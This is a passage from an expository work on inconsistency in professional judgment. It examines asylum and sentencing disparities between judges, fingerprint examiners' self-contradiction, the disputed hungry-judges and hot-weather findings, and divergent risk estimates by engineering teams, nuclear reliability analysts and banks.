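The same study found large gaps between cities. Chinese applicants won 7 percent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 percent in Orlando. Applicants are not randomly assigned to cities, so their claims may have differed in strength. The researchers knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees, but could not rule out that it did.

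### What predicted a grant

Having a lawyer or other representative was the strongest predictor of success. Applicants with one won 45.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent for those without. Some of this gap may exist because lawyers turn down hopeless cases. But Georgetown University's legal clinic won 89 percent of its cases, and two of the researchers, who had selected cases for it, say it does not pick only likely winners. Applicants who brought one dependent won 48.2 percent of the time, compared with 42.3 percent for those who brought none.

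These facts about applicants can't explain why two judges in the same building differ, because random assignment gives both judges similar numbers of applicants with lawyers and families, but facts about the judges might. Female judges granted asylum in 53.8 percent of cases and male judges in 37.3 percent. The gap remained in a regression that controlled for other factors, and a judge's career before appointment also mattered. But this 16.5-point gap is much smaller than the 83-point gap between the extreme judges in Miami. Male asylum officers granted asylum slightly more often than female officers (44 against 41 percent), so gender alone is unlikely to be the explanation.

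### Later asylum figures, and changes that aren't noise

Later work generally supports these results. A U.S. Government Accountability Office report also found significant variation between immigration courts. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues) uses machine learning to predict the outcomes of asylum cases, and argues that this predictability may be unjust. Prediction is weaker evidence of noise than a comparison of judges in the same building, because a program can also predict well from facts that should matter, such as conditions in the applicant's country.

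According to a press report reproduced on the blog Immigration Courtside, asylum grant rates for judges in San Francisco ranged from 3 to 91 percent, and the court as a whole denied 32 percent of claims between 2012 and 2017. The Los Angeles court denied 68 percent. Philip Schrag, one of the *Refugee Roulette* researchers, told the reporter that the variation had not changed. The president of the immigration judges' association discounted the statistics.

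Grant rates can also change over time for reasons unrelated to noise. A stricter legal rule lowers every judge's rate and may leave the spread between judges unchanged. A change in who sits on the court can move the average even if no judge decides differently. Miami's judges granted 23 percent of claims from the selected countries between 2000 and 2004, but three of them granted 38, 61 and 75 percent. If those three had left and judges typical of the rest had taken their cases, the court's rate would have fallen to about 17 or 18 percent, and the highest rate for any judge would have fallen from 75 percent to below 35.

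In that example, the court looks much less noisy after the lenient judges leave, but there is no evidence that its decisions are more accurate. The legal scholar Stephen Legomsky feared that politicians would respond to inconsistency in this way. According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, he warned that firing judges whom officials consider outliers would severely compromise the independence of the rest. Comparing the older figures with judge-by-judge rates for 2025 or 2026 therefore requires checking which judges were sitting and which rules they were applying. The best comparison is between judges who worked in the same court during the same months.

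### Sentences before and after the federal guidelines

Congress hoped that binding sentencing guidelines, which applied to federal crimes committed from November 1987, would reduce differences between judges. A grid combined the seriousness of the crime with the offender's criminal record to give a narrow range of sentences, with the top usually no more than 25 percent above the bottom. A judge could go outside the range only if the judge explained what made the case unusual, or if the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped convict someone else.

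Anderson and colleagues found that the expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 17 percent (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11 percent (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The gap shrank more as a percentage than in months because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35. Allowing for chance, the true drop was probably between two and ten percentage points. The gap also narrowed among judges who served in both periods, and when the researchers held the mix of offences constant.

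The 17 percent difference is much smaller than in the 1981 experiment, where level noise of 2.7 years on an average term of seven years implies a gap of roughly 40 percent between two judges' averages. The experiment covered the whole country, including the harsher South, while Anderson and colleagues compared judges within one office. The experiment's invented offenders were also more extreme than an ordinary caseload. Even so, the contrast suggests that the experiment exaggerated how much neighbouring judges differ in average severity.

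Two judges would differ by more on a single defendant than the 17 percent gap between their averages. If level noise is between 11 and 35 percent of the total, as in the two experiments, that gap corresponds to a difference of roughly 30 to 50 percent for the same defendant. This estimate is rough because it assumes that real judges disagree in the same proportions as judges reading files.

Comparing averages may also understate the guidelines' effect, because it would miss most of any reduction in pattern noise. In 1981, most of the pattern noise in prison terms came from judges giving different weights to facts such as the type of crime and the criminal record. The guidelines prescribed those weights, so they may have reduced pattern noise considerably.

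Hofer and colleagues also used randomly assigned cases and concluded that the guidelines had "modest but meaningful success". For some types of crime, judges became more consistent only in some cities or not at all, and differences between regions grew for some cases, particularly drug trafficking. According to Anderson and colleagues, a draft of the paper put the share of variation in sentences due to the judge at 2.32 percent in 1984–85 and 1.08 percent in 1994–95. The gap in months between judges matters more to a defendant than these shares, which are small because crimes range from minor theft to large-scale trafficking, making the total variation in sentences enormous.

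### Did the guidelines cause the drop?

Comparing averages before and after 1987 can't separate the guidelines' effect from that of other changes. In 1986 Congress had passed laws setting long mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which also left judges less choice. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these laws contributed substantially to the drop. They also estimate that only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 came under the guidelines, because many of the crimes were older and some judges had doubted that the guidelines were constitutional. In their most cautious comparison, which skips 1988, the gap for the same judges fell only from about 17 to 13 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

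The US Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, used another method in its 1991 evaluation. It matched offenders sentenced before and after the guidelines on the facts the guidelines treat as relevant. Hofer and colleagues report that for unarmed bank robbers with previous convictions, the gap between a severe sentence (the 90th percentile) and a lenient one (the 10th) fell from 138 months to 26. Variation in the sentences judges announced fell in all eight groups the Commission studied.

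This evidence has two weaknesses. The Commission defined similar offenders by its own criteria, so, as Anderson and colleagues object, the comparison mainly confirms that judges followed the guidelines once they had to. It also covered only 479 of the 25,940 cases sentenced in 1990. Random assignment avoids the first problem because researchers don't have to decide which offenders deserve the same sentence.

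Parole complicates both methods. Before the guidelines, parole officials used their own grid to decide when most prisoners were released, and probably evened out some of the differences between judges. The 1984 reform abolished parole. In the Commission's study, variation in the time prisoners could expect to serve fell significantly in only three of the eight groups. Consistency in time served may therefore have improved less than the announced sentences suggest.

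### After the guidelines became advisory

Since the Supreme Court's 2005 decision, judges have had to consider the guidelines but not follow them. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report by TRAC, a data centre at Syracuse University, compares 873 judges who together sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. TRAC looked at 159 courthouses where at least two judges had each sentenced 50 or more people, and compared the judges' median sentences within each courthouse. In half of the courthouses, the highest and lowest medians were at least 16 months apart. They were identical in seven courthouses and more than 60 months apart in five.

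The gap between the highest and lowest judge tends to grow with the number of judges. The last column of this table estimates the typical gap between two randomly chosen judges, assuming the medians follow a normal distribution.

| Courthouse | Judges | Lowest median | Middle judge | Highest median | Estimated gap between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 23 | 0 months | 30 | 64 | 19 |
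| Manhattan | 33 | 0 | 24 | 45 | 12 |
| Chicago | 22 | 24 | 33 | 52.5 | 8 |
| San Diego | 16 | 10 | 12 | 30 | 6 |
| Miami | 12 | 21 | 27 | 37 | 6 |

These gaps are larger than the 3.9 months that Anderson and colleagues found under binding guidelines, but they don't prove that judges' sentences diverged after 2005. TRAC didn't correct for chance differences in the cases each judge received, which inflate the gaps. It also used medians, and a judge's median sentence can jump from zero to several months when the share of defendants sent to prison rises from just under half to just over half. A fair comparison would apply the same method to the same courts under binding and advisory rules.

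TRAC's study from about a decade earlier gave broadly similar results, although some courthouses have since become more consistent and others less. TRAC thinks many of these changes reflect turnover among the judges. It also warns that assignment isn't always random, partly because semi-retired judges may take on specialised work, and that a difference between judges doesn't by itself prove unfairness.

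### What the rules did to disagreement

Experience with binding guidelines suggests that detailed rules can make professionals more consistent, but that they still disagree wherever someone has to interpret a rule. Hofer and colleagues describe a small study that amounts to a noise audit of the guidelines. Researchers sent the same description of a drug conspiracy with four defendants to 46 probation officers, who calculate the recommended sentence for the judge, and asked them to decide how much of the drugs each defendant should answer for. Their recommended sentences for the least important defendant ranged from one year to five. The Commission clarified the rule in 1992, but the study can't show how much that helped.

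Rules can also move discretion to other people. Under the guidelines, the sentence depended heavily on the charges and on the facts in the plea agreement, and prosecutors largely controlled both. In a survey that Hofer and colleagues cite, 75 percent of federal trial judges said prosecutors had the greatest influence on the final sentence. Stephen Schulhofer and Ilene Nagel estimated that prosecutors and defence lawyers got around the guidelines in 20 to 35 percent of cases.

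Prosecutors also differed a good deal. A judge could reduce a sentence for cooperation only if the prosecutor requested it, and such reductions rose from under 5 percent of cases in 1989 to nearly 20 percent by the mid-1990s. Anderson and colleagues report that in 1994 judges granted them in 8.5 percent of cases in Connecticut and 49.3 percent in eastern Pennsylvania.

This is a serious objection to using the 11 percent figure as a measure of the whole system. Random assignment spreads each prosecutor's cases across all the judges, so a harsh or lenient prosecutor shifts every judge's average alike. The measured gap between judges could therefore shrink even as outcomes came to depend more on which prosecutor had the case. Nobody has shown that this effect was large enough to cancel the gain in consistency among judges. The figures for Connecticut and Pennsylvania compare regions with different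 crimes and office policies, and some research finds that discretion doesn't always move to prosecutors when judges lose it. An investigator could settle the matter by giving several prosecutors in one office the same evidence and asking each what charges they would bring.

Rules can also make judges apply a poor standard consistently. Federal law punished trafficking one gram of crack cocaine like trafficking 100 grams of powder cocaine. Following that ratio added no noise to sentences. Hofer and colleagues report that the Sentencing Commission later studied the ratio, found no sufficient reason for it and proposed equal treatment of the two drugs, which Congress rejected. The ratio mainly affected Black defendants and largely explained why the gap between their average sentences and those of white defendants widened in the guidelines' first years.

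## The same assessor judging the same case differently

A court sentences each defendant once, so its records can't show whether the same judge would have chosen the same sentence a month later. To measure this occasion noise directly, an investigator must have the same assessor judge a case twice without recognising it the second time.

The usual method is to mix a few old cases into a stream of new ones, change the names and other surface details, and leave weeks or months between the two judgments. Most audits can't do this. They run for a day or so and use a handful of detailed cases, and an underwriter who has priced an unusual policy will probably remember it. The best evidence therefore comes from professionals who see large numbers of cases that look alike, such as fingerprints or tissue samples. (An AI model that grades work is easier to retest, because it can score the same answer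 twice with no memory of the first time.)

### Examiners shown their own old prints

Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) tested five fingerprint experts on prints from their own casework. The experts had agreed to take part but didn't know whether or when a test would come. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, each had declared the prints a match five years earlier. Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain none would change their minds.

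This time the experts heard a story linking the prints to the FBI's mistaken identification after the Madrid bombing, which suggested that the prints did not match. They could use their normal laboratory equipment. The Psychologist reports that only one expert called the prints a match again, while three said they did not match and one could not decide.

The experiment had no comparison group that saw the old prints without the story, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The large retest of fingerprint examiners gives a rough benchmark. After seven months and with no misleading story, examiners changed 11 percent of their identifications, and 31 percent of those they had rated difficult. At the 11 percent rate, four or more changes out of five would happen less than once in a thousand tries, and only about 3 percent of the time even if all five pairs had been difficult. The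 story therefore probably mattered, but a sample of five is too small to show how much.

Dror's next experiment, published later the same year, had a less dramatic result. Six experts each judged eight crime-scene prints that they had examined before, again without knowing it. Before judging four of the prints, they received false information suggesting that the prints did or did not come from the criminal. Four of the six experts contradicted themselves at least once, and one did so three times, according to a press report reposted by LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. They changed six of 48 decisions, or 12.5 percent, mostly on difficult prints. That is close to the rate in the retest, which used no false information. With only 48 decisions, though, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 25 percent.

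In ordinary casework, one examiner may hear that the suspect has confessed while another hears nothing, so their answers may differ for a reason unrelated to the prints. If every examiner heard the same misleading story, they would tend to share an error instead. Removing such information from the file would reduce both problems.

### Pathologists and software developers

Repeat tests outside forensics also show a good deal of inconsistency. Kahneman and colleagues gave two examples in a 2016 article. When pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the correlation between their two sets of ratings was 0.61. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71 percent on average.

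If the pathologists' ratings were equally spread out on both occasions, a correlation of 0.61 means that 39 percent of the variance in one set of ratings is occasion noise. As with the insurance agency managers, this inconsistency limits agreement between colleagues. Even the ratings of two pathologists with identical policies would correlate at only 0.61.

The developers' 71 percent is larger than the 55 percent median difference between the insurance company's underwriters. If both percentages are calculated the same way, 71 percent corresponds to a developer who estimates 10 hours on one day and about 21 on another. Two different developers would probably have differed by at least as much, so the larger figure doesn't mean that one developer varies more than a whole team. It suggests only that estimating software work is harder than pricing a policy, or that the developers took less care.

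### The influence of the previous case

Repeat tests show how much an assessor's judgments vary but usually not why. Court records can help explain the variation when cases arrive in an arbitrary order, because the previous case then gives no information about the merits of the next. If a judge's decisions still depend on the previous decision, two identical applicants could get different answers because of who came before them.

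Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), cited by Meier, Levav and colleagues in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025), studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. They attributed these groups' behaviour to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result due. A judge who has just granted asylum thus becomes more likely to refuse the next applicant. Researchers can check whether an umpire's call was wrong because a pitch either crosses the strike zone or doesn't.

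Israeli parole judges show the opposite pattern. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, found that a judge who had granted a large share of requests earlier in the day was more likely to grant the next one. Generous moods may last, or strong cases may arrive together, perhaps from the same prison. The previous case plausibly influences judgments in both settings, but clearly not in the same way.

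### Parole rulings and meal breaks

Danziger and colleagues' study is much better known for its finding about meal breaks. It covered 1,112 rulings, most of them on parole, made by eight experienced judges on 50 days over ten months. The judges chaired two boards that handled about 40 percent of Israel's parole requests. Each judge decided 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, and stopped for a morning snack and for lunch, which split the day into three sessions.

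The share of favourable rulings started at about 65 percent, fell to nearly zero by the end of each session, and returned to about 65 percent after the break. The pattern also held among similar prisoners. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier imprisonment, between 52 and 63 percent of those heard among the first three cases in a session succeeded, depending on how long they had served, compared with between 9 and 27 percent of those heard among the last three. Some of these groups were small. All eight judges were more favourable at the start of a session than at the end.

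The researchers suggest that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easiest decision, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Refusals did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes against 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written decisions were about half as long. The researchers don't claim to have shown that hunger was responsible, because every break included food and they could not separate the effect of eating from that of resting. They also did not measure the judges' mood or fatigue.

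No prisoner's case came before a judge twice in the study by Danziger and colleagues, so the study depends on early and late cases in a session being alike. They argue that the cases were alike. The judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case, and the order of cases depended mainly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Lawyers waited in a separate room and could not see how many cases had gone before. The seriousness of the crime, the time served and the existence of a rehabilitation plan did not change systematically within a session.

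### Lawyers, long cases and an implausibly large effect

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined the original data and a further 227 decisions, and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and others involved in the hearings. They concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session and were less likely to win parole, and boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard*, defended the finding and reported that the decline remained after they allowed for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not say whether it remained as large.

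Glöckner then showed that a judge who was never tired or hungry could produce much of the same pattern. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36 percent deserved a favourable ruling, and limited each session to 60 minutes. Favourable rulings took longer, as they did in Israel. The simulated judge could roughly estimate how long the next case would take and put it off until after the break if it seemed likely to exceed the limit.

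With five minutes left, 12 percent of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones, so about 13 percent of the cases that would fit would be favourable. The success rate therefore falls towards the end of the session even though the judge treats every prisoner correctly. The judge starts the next session with the long cases put off from this one, which raises the success rate just after the break.

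This explanation only works if judges or their staff have some idea how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew no details in advance. When Glöckner simulated judges without that foresight, the success rate dropped by only about 15 percentage points, and only because he copied the original study's decision to discard the last 5 percent of cases in each session. He estimates that his explanation accounts for a drop of 15 to 45 points. It doesn't explain why the success rate was about 65 percent at the start of the day, compared with about 45 percent in the simulation.

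In *Impossibly hungry judges*, Lakens (2017) argues that the original result is too large for any psychological cause. Glöckner calculated that a fall from 65 to 5 percent is more than twice the size psychologists conventionally call large. When 23 laboratories tested 2,142 participants to see whether mental effort weakens self-control, they found an effect close to zero. Lakens concludes that psychologists should stop teaching and citing the hungry judges finding. He argues convincingly that a drop of 60 percentage points must come largely from something other than fatigue, but his argument doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

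### New data from the same parole boards

Meier and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, collected new records from the same setting for 2005, 2006 and 2008. They excluded postponed decisions, agreed outcomes, requests that weren't new parole applications and some other cases, which left 804 rulings. The success rate fell from about 60 percent at the start of a session to around 30 percent later on. This drop was smaller than in the original study, perhaps partly because they kept the last cases of each session, which the original study discarded.

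They also found that lawyers were more common early in the session, which supports Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, but the imbalance seems too small to explain the drop. The first three cases were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer, and having one raised the chance of parole by 18 points. Multiplying these figures gives a gap of only about three points. With legal representation and other facts held constant, each later place in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 points, or about 14 points over ten places.

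The researchers' tests of Glöckner's explanation are mixed. If judges put off long cases until after the break, cases should be longer at the start of a session, but the researchers found no such trend. However, their estimate is uncertain enough to allow for a difference of almost three minutes over ten places, which is more than the average difference in length between favourable and unfavourable rulings, so the test could easily have missed such a trend. A more persuasive result is that the decline shrank but did not disappear when they left out the first three or the last three cases.

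Some doubts remain. According to the 2011 study, lawyers' arrival times set the order of cases. According to officials cited in the 2025 paper, the prison service set it at random, though delayed vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. A random order doesn't explain why prisoners with lawyers came first. Meier and colleagues also use the order of cases to study whether early release prevents reoffending, so their main result depends on the order being arbitrary. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing the records, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

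Even allowing for these criticisms, there is probably a modest decline within each session, between a fifth and a half of the original size. Its cause is unknown. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, also considers the effect doubtful and objects to legal scholars using it to argue for replacing or assisting judges with AI. Even if the whole decline is real, it may not be general. Plonsky and co-authors, cited by Meier and colleagues, found that asylum applicants heard *earlier* in the day did worse.

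### Hot days and harsh judges

Research on the effect of weather has held up less well. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported in 2019 that US immigration judges granted asylum less often on warmer days. They estimated that a day 10°F warmer reduced the grant rate by about 1.1 percentage points, or 6.55 percent of the average rate. Roodman (2025) reviewed the dispute that followed in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*.

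Another researcher, Holger Spamann, found several errors in the data. Heyes and Saberian had averaged the weather from 6am to 4pm in Greenwich time instead of local time, and had given the court in Arlington, Virginia, the weather in Arlington, Texas. They had counted withdrawn or abandoned applications as refusals by the judge, and had used the date a case was completed as the date of its hearing. Correcting the errors cut the estimate by two-thirds, and chance could explain what was left. In a larger sample covering 1990 to 2019, the estimate changed direction.

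Heyes and Saberian accepted many of the corrections but recovered their result by leaving out Chinese applicants, arguing that a special law had given judges less discretion over most of them. Roodman found that judges differed as widely over Chinese applicants as over others. He also found that their similar result for parole decisions in California did not hold when he moved the period from 2012–15 to 2016–19. He concludes that the findings came from selective reporting, in which striking results are more likely to be chosen and published.

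Among studies of criminal courts elsewhere, one in New South Wales found essentially no effect of temperature, while others in Texas and India found harsher outcomes on hot days. Other researchers have linked harsher rulings to lost sleep and to defeats for the judge's college football team. These studies face a similar risk, because a researcher with thousands of court decisions can test many possible influences and report only the one that shows an effect. Such a result deserves much more confidence if it also appears in records the researcher had not seen when choosing the method.

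### How large occasion noise is next to differences between people

The repeat tests provide the firmest evidence, at least for fingerprints, where occasion noise² was about 70 percent of system noise² when the prints came from different fingers. That proportion won't hold for every profession. Fingerprint examiners share training and choose from a small set of permitted answers, which limits how far their settled views can diverge. Judges have much more freedom to differ about punishment, so occasion noise is probably a smaller share of their disagreement, though neither sentencing experiment can confirm this.

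Court records suggest that mood and circumstance matter less than which judge hears the case. The asylum decisions in the temperature study come from nearly the same years as the *Refugee Roulette* data, in which the strictest and most lenient Miami judges granted asylum to Colombian applicants at rates 83 percentage points apart. If the original weather estimate is right, a day 30°F warmer would lower an applicant's chances by about three percentage points. The 30-point fall in the newer parole data is much larger but still well short of the Miami gap.

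These comparisons understate occasion noise, because researchers can find in records only the influences they think to look for, and only if those influences push many decisions in the same direction. If a judge is lenient on one hot afternoon and severe on the next for no identifiable reason, the average for hot afternoons doesn't move. The fingerprint examiners who changed their answers after seven months also had no known reason to do so, and the changes were found only because the examiners were given the same prints again. Weak evidence about hunger or heat is therefore a poor guide to how consistent a judge is, and removing every known distraction might leave most of the inconsistency in place.

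## Teams of engineers, banks and security analysts assessing the same risk

The underwriters, judges and fingerprint examiners in the earlier studies received finished evidence, so they could differ only in how they weighed it. Many professional assessments require more work before that point. A team of engineers has to decide what could go wrong at a plant, find failure data and choose models before it can calculate a risk. A study in which everyone judges identical evidence is a same-file comparison. An exercise in which several teams each do the whole job on one system, as in most joint tests of AI models, is a whole-process comparison. Whole-process comparisons usually produce much more disagreement.

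### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

Around 1990 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had eleven teams analyse an ammonia storage facility, and their risk figures differed widely. The centre later ran a similar exercise, called ASSURANCE, with the Danish national laboratory Risø. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries each analysed the same plant between 1998 and 2001. The teams came from a government safety regulator, consultancies, research institutes and a university.

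The plant stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals where ships and trucks unloaded. All the teams visited the site once, received the same documents and saw the answers to each other's questions. Each team then listed the possible accidents, estimated how often each would happen and calculated how far the toxic cloud would spread.

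The teams estimated how far from the plant a person who was always there would face a one in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident. One team's average distance was 125 metres and another's was 1,310 metres. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of deaths ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 if the most pessimistic team is left out.

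All six teams that calculated this figure nevertheless agreed that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit of 10 deaths at that frequency. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant, which put it far over the limit. The teams would probably have disagreed about a plant close to the limit.

### Accidents, failure data and models

The teams' lists of accidents differed a good deal in detail, but every team found the most important ones, so the choice of accidents added little to the spread in this exercise. To find what caused the rest, the organisers had all the teams assess the same eleven accidents.

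Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and for some accidents their first estimates were thousands of times apart. For pipes, the main reason was that the seventh team, which didn't calculate probabilities, had supplied the accident descriptions. It imagined a pipe breaking at a particular point and counted the safety barriers that would have to fail. The other teams needed a length of pipe, because a single point has no failure rate, and for one pipe they chose anything from 10 to 1,000 metres. They also differed over how many hours a year a pipe was in use.

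The organisers then gave every team the same version of these facts and had them recalculate. For seven of the accidents, the table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, calculated from the published frequencies.

| Accident | First estimates | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch discharge pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
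| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| Ship's unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The extremes depend heavily on single teams, so the typical gap between two teams is also useful. For the five pipe accidents, that gap fell from a factor of about 22 to about 4. For the six accidents involving tanks and unloading arms, it stayed at a factor of about 16. Lauridsen and colleagues say that the second round narrowed the range to a factor of between 10 and 100 for everything except the truck's unloading arm, but in their table the estimates for the ship's arm, the ship's tank and the truck's tank also remained more than 100 times apart.

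Shared assumptions helped with pipes because the teams had disagreed about facts that someone could look up. For tanks and unloading arms, the teams still disagreed about which causes of failure to count and which published failure rates to use. Two teams used the same source for the failure rate of the refrigerated tank but took figures from it that differed by a factor of 50, partly because they understood the tank's double wall differently. For the truck's unloading arm, one team added three causes of failure, such as the truck moving by accident, for which no data existed, and its guesses about them made up most of its estimate. The other five teams' estimates were within a factor of 40 of each other.

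The third source of disagreement was how the teams modelled the release. They calculated the distance at which the ammonia would still be concentrated enough to kill 1 percent of people exposed for half an hour. For the rupture of a ship's tank, the answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres in calm weather. Part of this range arose because nobody knew what share of the ammonia evaporates when it spills on water. The teams' estimates, all based on published sources and experiments, ran from 8 to 60 percent.

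Much of the remaining disagreement about distances arose because teams interpreted the same wording differently. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole tank vanished and released its contents into the air. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed that 40 percent of the roof broke. These teams' distances ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. By contrast, for the break of a short pipe attached to the same tank, everyone used the same textbook equation, and the teams' release rates differed by a factor of only 2.3.

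The organisers rated the definition of the accident as the most important cause of the spread in the calculated risk, followed by the failure rates for unloading arms and pressurised tanks, and the choice between models for light and heavy gases. They called disagreement that comes from analysts' choices and constraints, rather than from gaps in scientific knowledge, "operational" uncertainty, and concluded that it occurs throughout the process.

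These differences would matter to a town planner. If a pressurised tank ruptured, the zone of possible deaths would extend 570 metres by one team's figures and 3,800 metres by another's. French planning rules rely on distances like these and Dutch rules on probabilities, and experts often argue over which approach is better. In this exercise, the gap between teams could be larger than the gap between the two approaches.

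### Ranking the accidents

The six teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, even though their numbers were far apart. Level noise, meaning that some teams were more pessimistic overall than others, made up only about 28 percent of the squared disagreement on the eight accidents that all six teams estimated in the second round. We calculated this from the logarithms of the published estimates, so that a factor of ten counts the same for rare and common accidents. On average, the most pessimistic team's estimates were eight times the middle of the group, and the most optimistic team's were a quarter of it.

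The teams could agree on the ranking despite so much pattern noise because some accidents were far more likely than others. On average, the teams thought a ship's unloading arm would fail about 10,000 times as often as a truck's tank would rupture. A wide range of cases makes assessors look more consistent in their rankings, as it does in the intraclass correlation.

The team that counted barriers ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, while the other six teams all ranked it among the least likely. Its method gave a weak barrier the same credit as a strong one.

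### Predicting operators' mistakes

Nobody could check the estimates in the chemical exercises, because that would have meant counting accidents over 100,000 years. Nuclear engineers have been able to test some of their predictions. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the probability that a plant's operators will fail to take a necessary action, such as shutting a valve in time. In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its partners, 13 teams of analysts made such predictions for emergencies that 14 real crews faced in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) presents the combined results.

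The simulated emergencies were a broken tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water that carries heat away from the reactor. Each had an easy version and a difficult one, in which some instruments failed. The organisers defined 15 possible failures, such as not starting emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. The analysts received detailed descriptions of the scenarios but no results. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions.

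For the broken tube, the predicted probabilities for a single failure typically spanned a factor of up to 100, even after the organisers set aside the highest and lowest. For the loss of water, they spanned a factor of 10 or slightly more. No method gave consistently high or low probabilities, so most of the disagreement was pattern noise. NRC warns that none of the methods in the study was reliably cautious, although regulators often assume that certain simple methods err on the side of caution and use them to screen out minor risks.

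Many teams also underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the most difficult tasks in the simulator. In one scenario, the crews first had to realise that a relief valve was leaking. Every crew failed, but one team had put the probability of failure at 2.5 percent. That team had assumed that crews would understand the situation once they had opened the right emergency procedure, but the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's behaviour as they worked through the steps.

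In another scenario, seven of ten crews didn't start emergency cooling in time. Analysts usually assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail at the next step, so most teams predicted a high chance that these crews would also miss the last opportunity to prevent damage to the reactor core. All seven succeeded. By then they had more time and less to do, and the instrument readings had become obviously wrong.

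The simulator is much less useful for checking predictions about easy tasks. If none of ten crews fails, the true probability of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 17 percent, which fits almost any prediction. The organisers therefore gave more weight to whether a team had ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, which they judged from the recordings as well as the failures. Many teams ranked the tasks wrongly, and some gave nearly the same probability to tasks of very different difficulty.

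### Is it the method or the team?

Disagreement in the simulator study could come from the methods or from the people using them. If each team uses one method and their effects are independent, the two add up like the other parts of noise:

spread between analyses² = spread between methods² + spread between teams using one method²

The 13 teams produced 14 analyses, and almost every method had only one team, so the study measured the total disagreement but couldn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team. An unusual prediction from the only team using a method might reflect either the method or the team.

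Two teams used SPAR-H, which starts from a standard probability of failure and multiplies it according to the analyst's ratings of factors such as stress, complexity and available time. Teams that choose the same ratings always get the same probability, so the arithmetic adds no noise. But the method gives little guidance on which factors to rate as harmful, or how strongly. Teams using SPAR-H or similar methods chose different factors and weighted them differently, partly because some understood the scenario in more depth than others. Two SPAR-H teams are too few to show how large this effect is.

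A single team's results can also depend on how it applies its method. The team that had predicted a 2.5 percent chance of failure skipped the analysis of crews' thinking in the first set of scenarios, as its method allowed. After seeing the results, it included that analysis in the second set, and its predictions improved, though this may be because the second set suited the method better.

The obvious remedy is to give each method to several teams. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up on an American plant simulator, for which the organisers planned to do this. If the methods cause most of the spread, a regulator can reduce it by choosing one method and requiring everyone to use it. If the teams cause it, a common method will leave most of the disagreement in place until someone also specifies how to choose the inputs. The pipe lengths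 in ASSURANCE and the ratings in SPAR-H both suggest that inputs matter a great deal.

### Banks rating the same borrowers

Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and the estimates determine how much capital they must hold against losses. Regulators therefore want to know whether two banks would give the same loan the same risk weight. Comparing the banks' average risk weights can't answer this, because the averages also depend on what each bank has lent and to whom. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2013) concluded in *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* that these differences accounted for up to three quarters of the variation between banks.

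For a fairer test, the committee had 32 international banks evaluate a common set of governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, differences in these estimates could move the reported ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one point. One likely reason for the disagreement is that such borrowers rarely default, so each bank has little data for estimating the risk. The European Banking Authority now compares EU banks' estimates in this way every year.

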